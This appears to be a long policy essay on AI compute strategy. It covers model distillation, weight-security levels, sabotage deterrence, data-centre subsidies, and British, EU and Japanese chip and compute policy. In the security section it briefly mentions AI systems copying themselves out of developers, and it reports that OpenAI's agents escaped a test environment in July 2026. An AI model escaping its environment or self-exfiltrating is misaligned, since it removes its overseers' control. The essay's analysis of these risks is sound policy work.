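A rival can use distillation to imitate a model with only that model's answers. Anyone who can buy access can collect those, so even perfect security for the weights doesn't prevent distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with those companies, and its figures don't show how much the exchanges improved their models.

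A company can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are and watching for suspicious use, which costs much less than a new data center. But it can't stop distillation completely unless it stops selling the model, so guarding the model against theft is worth less. Guarding it still has some value because an imitation is usually weaker than the original.

Outsiders can't buy answers from an unreleased model, and stealing its weights is the most direct way to get it. Security is therefore worth the most between the end of training and public release. A company that keeps its best model for internal research needs the protection for longer.

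RAND points out that guarding a model's weights is pointless once the developer has released them. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that most known Chinese frontier models are open-weight and unprotected. Each open release also makes older closed models less valuable, and someone who wants a good programming assistant now has little need to steal one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic most of its revenue.

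A government that pays to guard models should therefore concentrate on a few, mainly unreleased ones, that have dangerous skills open models lack. It should expect the protection to lose value after several months and be willing to let a company relax it.

### Who bears the cost, and who should pay

Strict security slows research. Engineers at SL5 would need approval for every program that touches the weights, and a second person in the room for sensitive work. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that hurt productivity and collaboration. Some wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, company security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development.

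Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to notice. A safety researcher at a university can't examine a model that only forty people may use, and an employee in a closed compartment may not know enough to raise an alarm. Secrecy concentrates power inside the company too, which is dangerous if the model is strong enough to give the people who control it an advantage over everyone else. A government that demands SL4 or SL5 should therefore guarantee access for independent evaluators, who can usually test a model through a controlled connection without being able to copy the weights.

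Protecting models from theft also has a benefit that doesn't depend on foreign spies. Thiergart and colleagues note that defenses against foreign states overlap substantially with defenses against an AI system that tries to copy itself out of the company. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026, which makes such an escape a more practical concern than it once seemed.

Companies already have a good reason to protect what they paid for, so the argument for public money has to rest on harm to others. Nevo's example is a foreign state that secretly alters a model so that it fails in a war, which costs the developer nothing in peacetime. Nevo also thinks competition discourages spending on security, because a company that invests heavily in it falls behind if its competitors don't.

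A common legal requirement would solve the second problem without a subsidy, because it wouldn't put any American company at a disadvantage to another. Customers and shareholders, who also profit from the models, would pay for it. The government should pay for what companies can't buy, such as secret intelligence about who is trying to attack them. It could also fund research on secure chips, which would benefit the whole industry.

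Government ownership is harder to justify. Nevo proposes that the government own the full-scale SL5 data centers and run them through public-private partnerships. At $30 billion, they would cost $2 billion a year over 15 years, before interest. Part of that would pay for ordinary computing that somebody would have bought anyway. But after an investment bust, the public could be left with expensive data centers designed for models that nobody was training. Nevo recommends building small prototypes first, which would limit the loss.

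For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible measures. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage ranked first for importance, and partnerships to fund security that one company could not afford alone ranked sixth. The cheaper measures that ranked highest for cost-effectiveness included a public library of security tools and shared plans for responding to incidents. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand that business. The recommendations for cheaper measures are easier to trust, because a free library would earn a security company very little.

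In an investment bust, a bankrupt developer's creditors might also sell its weights to the highest bidder, which better security wouldn't prevent. Sullivan and Feldman suggest barring China from buying the intellectual property of failed AI companies. This rule would cost the public almost nothing, though creditors would get less for what they sell.

### Does a guarded lead make caution easier?

Theft can bring two rivals level, and both models of racing described earlier predict the most danger in a close race. Good security helps to keep rivals from drawing level this way, and it makes delaying a release more useful. If a company spends four months testing a dangerous model before release, a thief with a copy could use it throughout those months, so a company that doubts its security gains less from waiting.

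But four months isn't long, and as with other policies that preserve a lead, the extra caution depends on a way to hold back all the American developers at once.

Better security can also change what the rival does. A Chinese developer that expects to copy American models soon after they appear has less reason to pay for its own frontier training. If it can no longer copy them, it may build more data centers and compete directly. Better security would then preserve the American lead for a while but intensify the race later.

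An agreed slowdown would make some protection against theft more valuable, because a state that had promised to stop training new models could still try to steal one. Each side would also want to know that the other's most dangerous models were safe from third parties. However, inspectors would need to see inside data centers that security is meant to keep outsiders out of. Governments would have to design inspections that check how chips are being used without exposing the model weights. Fist and colleagues want to fund this kind of technology.

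### If sabotage keeps the peace

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals can deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival close to such dominance could disrupt the rival's AI training with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centers. If each state knows that the other would do this, neither has much reason to try.

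On this reasoning, a data center that nobody can watch or disrupt is dangerous, because a rival might attack before the center is finished rather than lose its only chance. Anyone who accepts the theory should therefore worry about public funding for SL5 security.

The conflict is smaller than it first appears. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want strong protection of weights against terrorists and other rogue groups, which SL3 or SL4 would provide. Preventing theft is also different from preventing sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues say the building requirements depend on whether a company wants to stop only theft or sabotage as well. A data center with perfectly safe weights could still be sabotaged, because its location is known and it depends on power lines and cooling equipment.

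A sealed network would rule out the milder form of sabotage, which is disrupting a training run by cyberattack. Beijing would then have to choose between accepting the project and attacking it physically. It would also know less about the project and could overestimate it. If the theory is right, SL5 could therefore make a crisis more dangerous, and it wouldn't protect the building from a missile.

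Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the theory. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), they question whether a state could tell how close its rival was, or stop the rival's project for long. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation for a visible attack, whereas here a state would have to strike first, based on an estimate about software. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about attacking a nuclear-armed rival also apply.

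Models are worth protecting from theft even though it's uncertain whether threats of sabotage keep the peace, because a thief gains a working model either way. That uncertainty is a good reason to tell a rival what new security is for. A government could announce that it was guarding weights against theft while continuing to discuss the purpose of its largest training projects. Beijing might not believe the announcement, but making it would still be better than saying nothing.

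### Security in exchange for help with data centers

In its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones" for AI clusters of at least 5 GW. The federal government would speed up permits, help finance new kinds of power plant and give the projects priority for scarce equipment such as turbines. In return, AI and computing companies would have to meet security requirements. IFP expects this exchange to make strong security commercially sensible, because faster construction would offset its cost.

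The timing is good because shielding, separate networks and controlled entrances are hard to add to a finished data center, whereas a company can improve its passwords at any time. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't add such features at short notice. Asking for them before construction keeps SL5, the highest security level, possible without forcing anyone to work under its rules now. If nobody ever needs SL5, the loss is the extra construction cost.

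The other half of the exchange is harder to defend. A 5 GW cluster adds a lot of compute, so the policy could speed up an AI race while making the resulting models harder to steal. It could also leave the public paying part of the bill for stranded power plants. A government can improve security without speeding up AI development.

The government also has less to offer companies in return for protecting their models than it did in 2025. The permitting act that Trump signed in December 2026 already gives many projects faster approval without requiring any protection of models. A company that builds on private land may need no federal help at all. And if the act's protection for existing permits proves strong, an agency may be unable to withdraw a permit from a company that breaks a security promise. It would be better to attach security conditions to loans, leases of federal land and equipment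 priority, because the government can write penalties into a contract.

The contract also needs a security standard suited to AI data centers. IFP suggests existing rules for defense contractors and government cloud services, but acknowledges that they don't fully protect AI data centers against the most sophisticated attackers. A company could meet every requirement and still be vulnerable to a state that wanted to steal its model. Until NIST or another body finishes an AI-specific standard, the contract should require government experts to try regularly to break in, and the company to fix any weaknesses they find.

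A better arrangement would separate security requirements from help with construction. A law could require something like SL3 from every developer whose models show dangerous skills in testing, wherever it builds its data centers. Most leading companies say they are already protecting their models against criminals, so the added cost should be modest, and the requirement would be useful in all four cases. A government that has already decided to help with a data center for other reasons could also ask for the security features that take years to build. Paying companies to build faster in exchange for better security makes sense only to someone who already wants them to build faster.

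## Do these policies suit countries without leading AI companies?

Most countries have no frontier AI developers, so they gain little from a law that makes such developers guard their models. If these countries pay for power lines, chip factories or researchers, they can't count a lead in AI among the benefits. They have to recover the money through better AI services, a safer supply of chips, tax revenue, or the ordinary uses of electricity and skill.

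Britain, the European Union and Japan are rich enough to copy most American policies, so they show how much a country's position matters. Britain is a borderline case because Google DeepMind is based in London but has belonged to Google since 2014.

### British power for foreign data centers

The British government estimates that the country will need 6 GW of AI data center capacity by 2030, about three times the capacity of all its data centers today, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). The government doesn't want hospitals, defense and other critical services to depend almost entirely on data centers overseas.

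The grid is the main obstacle. In October 2026 Microsoft pulled out of a planned £2 billion data center at Loughton in Essex, reportedly after the local network operator warned that enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s. Across Britain, contracts for large new connections grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to official figures in Computer Weekly's *UK government reforms could see datacentres jump grid connection queue*. By comparison, peak demand on February 11, 2026, was 45 GW.

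Many of these projects will never be built. Developers had good reason to apply early because a place in the queue was cheap and could become valuable, as National Law Review's *The New Race for Power* explains. The consultancy Oxford Economics expects about 6.2 GW of new data centers by 2030, according to ITPro's *The power challenges UK data centers face*, compared with the 50 GW that developers want to connect.

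Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has proposed a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt for data centers of 40 MW or more, according to Mondaq's *Connecting New GB Data Centres*. Developers would get the deposit back when their connection went live and lose it if they dropped out. This would discourage speculative requests at almost no public cost, so it is close to a no-regret policy. But a company could connect, collect its deposit and close two years later, leaving other customers to pay for the new lines. Minimum payments over many years, like those in Ohio, cover that risk better.

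The government also offers data centers faster planning decisions and help with power in designated "AI Growth Zones". The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Government to tackle speculative demand grid connection requests* proposes giving these zones priority for grid connections. The department also wants to favor electrified factories and vehicle charging, so it will have to choose among these uses when capacity is short.

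British electricity is also expensive. The average industrial price in 2023 was about 26 pence per kilowatt-hour, roughly four times the American average, according to government statistics. From 2027 the government plans to give data centers in Scottish zones a discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour, because Scottish wind farms often produce more power than the lines can carry south. A 500 MW site running constantly would save about £105 million a year. Even with the discount, at average prices it would pay roughly £750 million a year more than in the United States.

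Britain is therefore unlikely to outcompete other countries for data centers that could go anywhere, such as those that only train models. Specialised AI cloud companies contracted nearly five times as much European capacity in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, and two-thirds of the growth was in Scandinavia, where power is cheap, according to IO+'s *Funding data centers is drying up, electricity demand skyrockets* (2026). Clarissa Hahn of Oxford Economics told ITPro that companies build in Britain despite its electricity prices because they need to be close to their users. Those data centers would be useful even if Britain never trained a frontier model, and they need a grid connection more than cheaper electricity.

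Recruiting researchers is much cheaper. In 2025 the government announced a £54 million fund to bring 60 to 80 leading researchers and team members in AI and other fields to Britain over five years. That is £675,000 to £900,000 per person, but the fund costs about half as much as one year's discount for a single 500 MW site. Recruits in medicine or engineering would be valuable however fast AI advances, though American companies can hire them away.

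### Europe's 20% target for chips

The EU aims to make 20% of the world's cutting-edge and sustainable chips, by value, by 2030. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s strategy for microchips* (2025) concludes that the EU is very unlikely to meet this target and cites the European Commission's own forecast of 11.7%.

An earlier strategy from 2013 also failed. European chipmaking capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but the EU's share of world production fell because other regions grew faster. Meeting a market-share target depends on what other regions do, so Europe can build useful factories and still miss it.

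The Dutch machine maker ASML estimated in 2022 that Europe would need €63 billion of investment by 2030 to keep an 8% share, and €251 billion to reach 20%. ASML would sell many of the machines, so it has an interest in high spending. The EU's Chips Act aims to raise only about €86 billion, roughly half of it private. The Commission controls roughly 10% of the public funding and can't direct how member states spend the rest.

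Larger states can easily outbid the Commission. By May 2024 China had committed about €135 billion through state investment funds, according to industry figures cited by the auditors. The Commission can't match the American tax credit for chip factories either, because the member states control taxation. If each state offers its own tax breaks, they may bid against one another. Germany had promised Intel about €10 billion for a factory in Magdeburg, which Intel abandoned in 2025.

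Europe still has a good reason to want some chip factories. During the shortage that followed the pandemic, German car production fell to its 1975 level. But carmakers mostly need older types of chip, and the auditors found it hard to tell whether the Chips Act focuses enough on them. A modest program to keep carmakers and hospitals supplied would have some value in all four cases. The 20% target is a poor guide for that program because Europe could reach it and still be short of the chips its carmakers use.

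### Seven gigafactories and their customers

The Commission also wants up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centers where companies, universities and governments could train and run models. It hopes to combine up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion of private investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The EU and 18 member states would jointly buy computing time from the sites.

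Much of the public money isn't available yet. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, puts the committed amount at about €1 billion. The rest of the EU's own share depends on a 2028–2034 budget that politicians haven't agreed on.

The project is also late. The Commission had expected to choose the sites by the end of 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the latest delay "very regrettable" in November 2026 and hoped projects could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The deadline for bids to build the larger sites has since moved again, to December 30, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports. Builders would have up to 18 months from signing a contract to open a site. The gigafactories would therefore add little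 before 2029, and could come too late if advanced AI arrives early.

Virkkunen says the Commission expected four or five expressions of interest and received 77. But these came from people who wanted to build subsidised data centers, not rent them. In Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, anonymous bidders say that very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The tender requires an even split between training and running models, but these bidders estimate that demand is about 30% training and 70% running.

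Deutsche Telekom's experience is better evidence, because the company has to find customers for its own site. Its "AI factory" in Munich opened in February 2026 and was fully booked seven months later, according to Deutsche Telekom's *AI demand rises* (2026). The company is spending almost €250 million to expand it to 20 MW. Yet TelecomTV's *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion* reports that its chief executive, Tim Höttges, isn't sure a gigafactory of more than 100 MW would be profitable. Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* reports that he thinks the EU's terms promise too little use of the chips.

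Höttges may be bargaining for better terms, but expanding a full site to 20 MW is consistent with doubting one five times the size, because the first customers are the easiest to find. A government that treats a full waiting list in Munich as proof of demand for seven gigafactories could regret it.

### Japan's bet on Rapidus

Japan has concentrated much of its chip money on Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometer chips. The government had given it ¥2.6 trillion by June 2026, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). Planned support through fiscal 2027 exceeds ¥3 trillion (about $18.8 billion), according to Tech Times' *Rapidus Gets ¥150B as Japan Shifts From Chip Subsidies to Direct Ownership* (2026). In the February funding round, 32 private investors, including Toyota and Sony, put in only ¥167.6 billion. Their caution is a bad sign for Rapidus because some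 of them are natural customers for advanced chips.

Rapidus demonstrated working 2-nanometer transistors in July 2025 and plans to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027. But producing good chips continuously and at a profit is much harder than making a prototype. James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, also found that the company still had no committed large customer in July.

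In October, Rapidus announced 17 partners that will help customers design chips, but these partnerships are not orders. In Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026), one executive said his company, which uses TSMC, fears it couldn't go back if a switch to Rapidus failed. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, sees an opportunity for Rapidus among customers whose orders are too small for TSMC to prioritize.

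What Japan gets for its money depends largely on how many customers Rapidus attracts. The company hopes to make about 25,000 wafers a month within a year of starting production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors*. At that rate, $18.8 billion of public support spread over 15 years would come to about $4,200 per wafer. If the factory runs a quarter full, the figure would be about $16,700, more than half the roughly $30,000 that TSMC reportedly charges for a 2-nanometer wafer.

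Japan can benefit from the chipmaker Rapidus without having a frontier model. Rapidus could supply chips for robots and cars, and its factory would keep running during a blockade of Taiwan. But TSMC offers some of the same protection, because it already makes chips in Japan and has promised to upgrade its plants there. Rapidus would therefore add less protection than its supporters suggest, though Japan would control the company and would not depend on decisions made in Taiwan.

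Rapidus is a long gamble with some insurance value, not a no-regret policy. An investment bust would hurt it badly, since TSMC would have spare capacity and customers would have less reason to try a newcomer. Taxpayers may also wait a long time for a return. The company doesn't plan to go public until around the fiscal year ending in March 2032, according to 凤凰网's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026), which carries a Chinese version of a Reuters report.

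### Owning compute or renting it

A country can also rent computing power abroad. Suppose a government wants 10,000 AI chips for hospitals, universities and public services. Buying and housing them costs $500 million, or $100 million a year over a five-year life, and electricity and staff cost another $60 million a year. Owning the chips therefore costs $160 million a year, however much they are used. The table shows what renting the same computing time would cost. All prices are invented.

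| Share of the time in use | Rent at $1.50 per chip-hour | Rent at $3 | Rent at $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $39 million | $79 million | $158 million |
| 60% | $79 million | $158 million | $315 million |
| 90% | $118 million | $237 million | $473 million |

At $3 an hour, owning chips is cheaper than renting them only if they are busy more than about 60% of the time, which is why Höttges's worry about utilization matters. Rental companies can keep their chips busy by serving customers in many countries, but a small state with only its own users can't. High electricity prices also make owning chips more expensive in Britain.

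In an investment bust, bankrupt cloud companies might sell their chips cheaply, and rental prices would probably fall. At $1.50, renting is cheaper than owning even if the chips are in constant use, and a government that had bought its own would regret it. If advanced AI arrives early, rental prices could rise far above $3, and governments that own chips would benefit. Renting is also easier to reverse, since a government can let a contract expire.

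### What happens if access stops?

The main objection to renting is that a foreign government or company can cut off access, perhaps when the customer most needs it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. A hospital system that relied on such a model could have to replace it at short notice.

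Domestic data centers only partly solve this problem. The Commission has signed letters of intent for gigafactory chips with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, all American companies, so the US government could still block replacements. An American developer could also withdraw its model from a data center in Munich. But chips already installed would keep working for several years, and they could run open-weight models, which are only some months behind the best models.

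That is a good argument for keeping a reserve at home for hospitals, defense and other services that can't stop, but a much weaker one for 6 GW, which is 300 times the planned capacity of Telekom's Munich site. As with chip factories, the first part of the capacity is worth the most as insurance. For everything else, a government could rent computing capacity from suppliers in several countries and test in advance whether its services can switch models.

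Countries are also safer if the United States depends on them. Advanced chip factories need ASML's machines, and Japan supplies half of the world's silicon wafers. Withholding these would also hurt Europe and Japan, so the threat is a blunt form of protection. Still, defending an existing strength is probably cheaper than trying to overtake TSMC, and it pays off even if AI progress is slow.

### Policies that matter more, and less

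Technical expertise in government is worth at least as much in these countries as in the United States, because they have to judge systems they didn't build and can't easily inspect. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) argues that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over AI companies, the EU's market power and China's economic weight. Its AI Security Institute still gives it a way to be heard.

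A country of five million people can't afford an institute of that size. It could pay for a small team, share test results with its neighbors, and concentrate on questions that others neglect. American testers, for example, have little reason to check whether a model gives sound medical advice in Estonian, or whether its safeguards still work in that language. The team could also warn ministers when an expensive national data center isn't worth its cost.

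Protecting model weights is less urgent in countries where few companies have weights worth stealing. But a country that hosts a foreign model has to protect it, since a thief who can't get into a data center in the United States may try one in Britain. Britain's new Data Centre Covenant therefore asks projects to exceed baseline cybersecurity standards if they want priority for power. Most of the commercial loss from a theft would fall on the American developer, so the host country may spend too little on security unless the developer requires more by contract.

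Spreading computing over several places makes models harder to protect from theft. The telecoms company Telia and its partners want to build an AI gigafactory with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. That would protect customers if one site failed, but if every site held the same model, a thief could target any of the four locations, three of which are in countries that border Russia.

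Policies on skilled people change the most, because when the United States gains a researcher, another country has often lost one. In 2012 a University of Toronto team led by Geoffrey Hinton, a British researcher, made a breakthrough in image recognition. Google bought the team's small company the next year, and one team member, Ilya Sutskever, later became OpenAI's chief scientist. Canada gained prestige and a strong research community, but American companies got most of the commercial benefit.

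Suppose a state spends €200,000 training a researcher whose work then brings the country €50,000 a year more than it costs. The country gains €300,000 if the researcher stays for ten years but loses €100,000 if they leave after two. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore money the researcher might send home and the chance that they come back.) Training more AI specialists is therefore not a no-regret policy for a country that can't offer them work interesting enough to keep them.

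American restrictions on foreign graduates give other countries a chance to recruit them. The fees that the US has proposed could total more than $200,000 per person, while offering the same people a quick, cheap visa would cost Britain or Canada very little. The graduates' home countries may still lose them.

### Do smaller builders add to the race?

Smaller countries' own projects probably add little to racing. The United States and China had about 90% of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025. If all seven gigafactories needed about 100 MW each, they would add 0.7 GW of demand, while large customers could add 70 GW in PJM's region by 2038. AI chips are also scarce, so a chip that goes to Munich may be one fewer for an American frontier developer.

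The effect is larger when a country builds for American companies. A frontier developer that can't get enough electricity at home could use a data center in Scotland or Norway, where the host country's power would help it finish its next model sooner. The effect also depends on what the site is used for. Using a British data center to train an American company's next model adds to the race just as using one in Virginia would, while using it to run a service that answers patients' questions adds little.

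Rapidus would add to the world's supply of advanced chips if it succeeded, although some of its customers would only be moving orders from TSMC. Its factory in Hokkaido is also less likely to alarm China than a large American training site, unless Japan presents the factory as part of a joint effort to keep China behind.

Countries that host foreign data centers would matter more in an agreed slowdown. If the United States and China limited training at home, a developer might try to move a large training run to a third country, so inspectors would need access there too. A government that wants to host these data centers could prepare by requiring operators to report very large training runs. The rule would cost little, and it is much easier to write into a contract before construction than to impose on a company that already pays local taxes.
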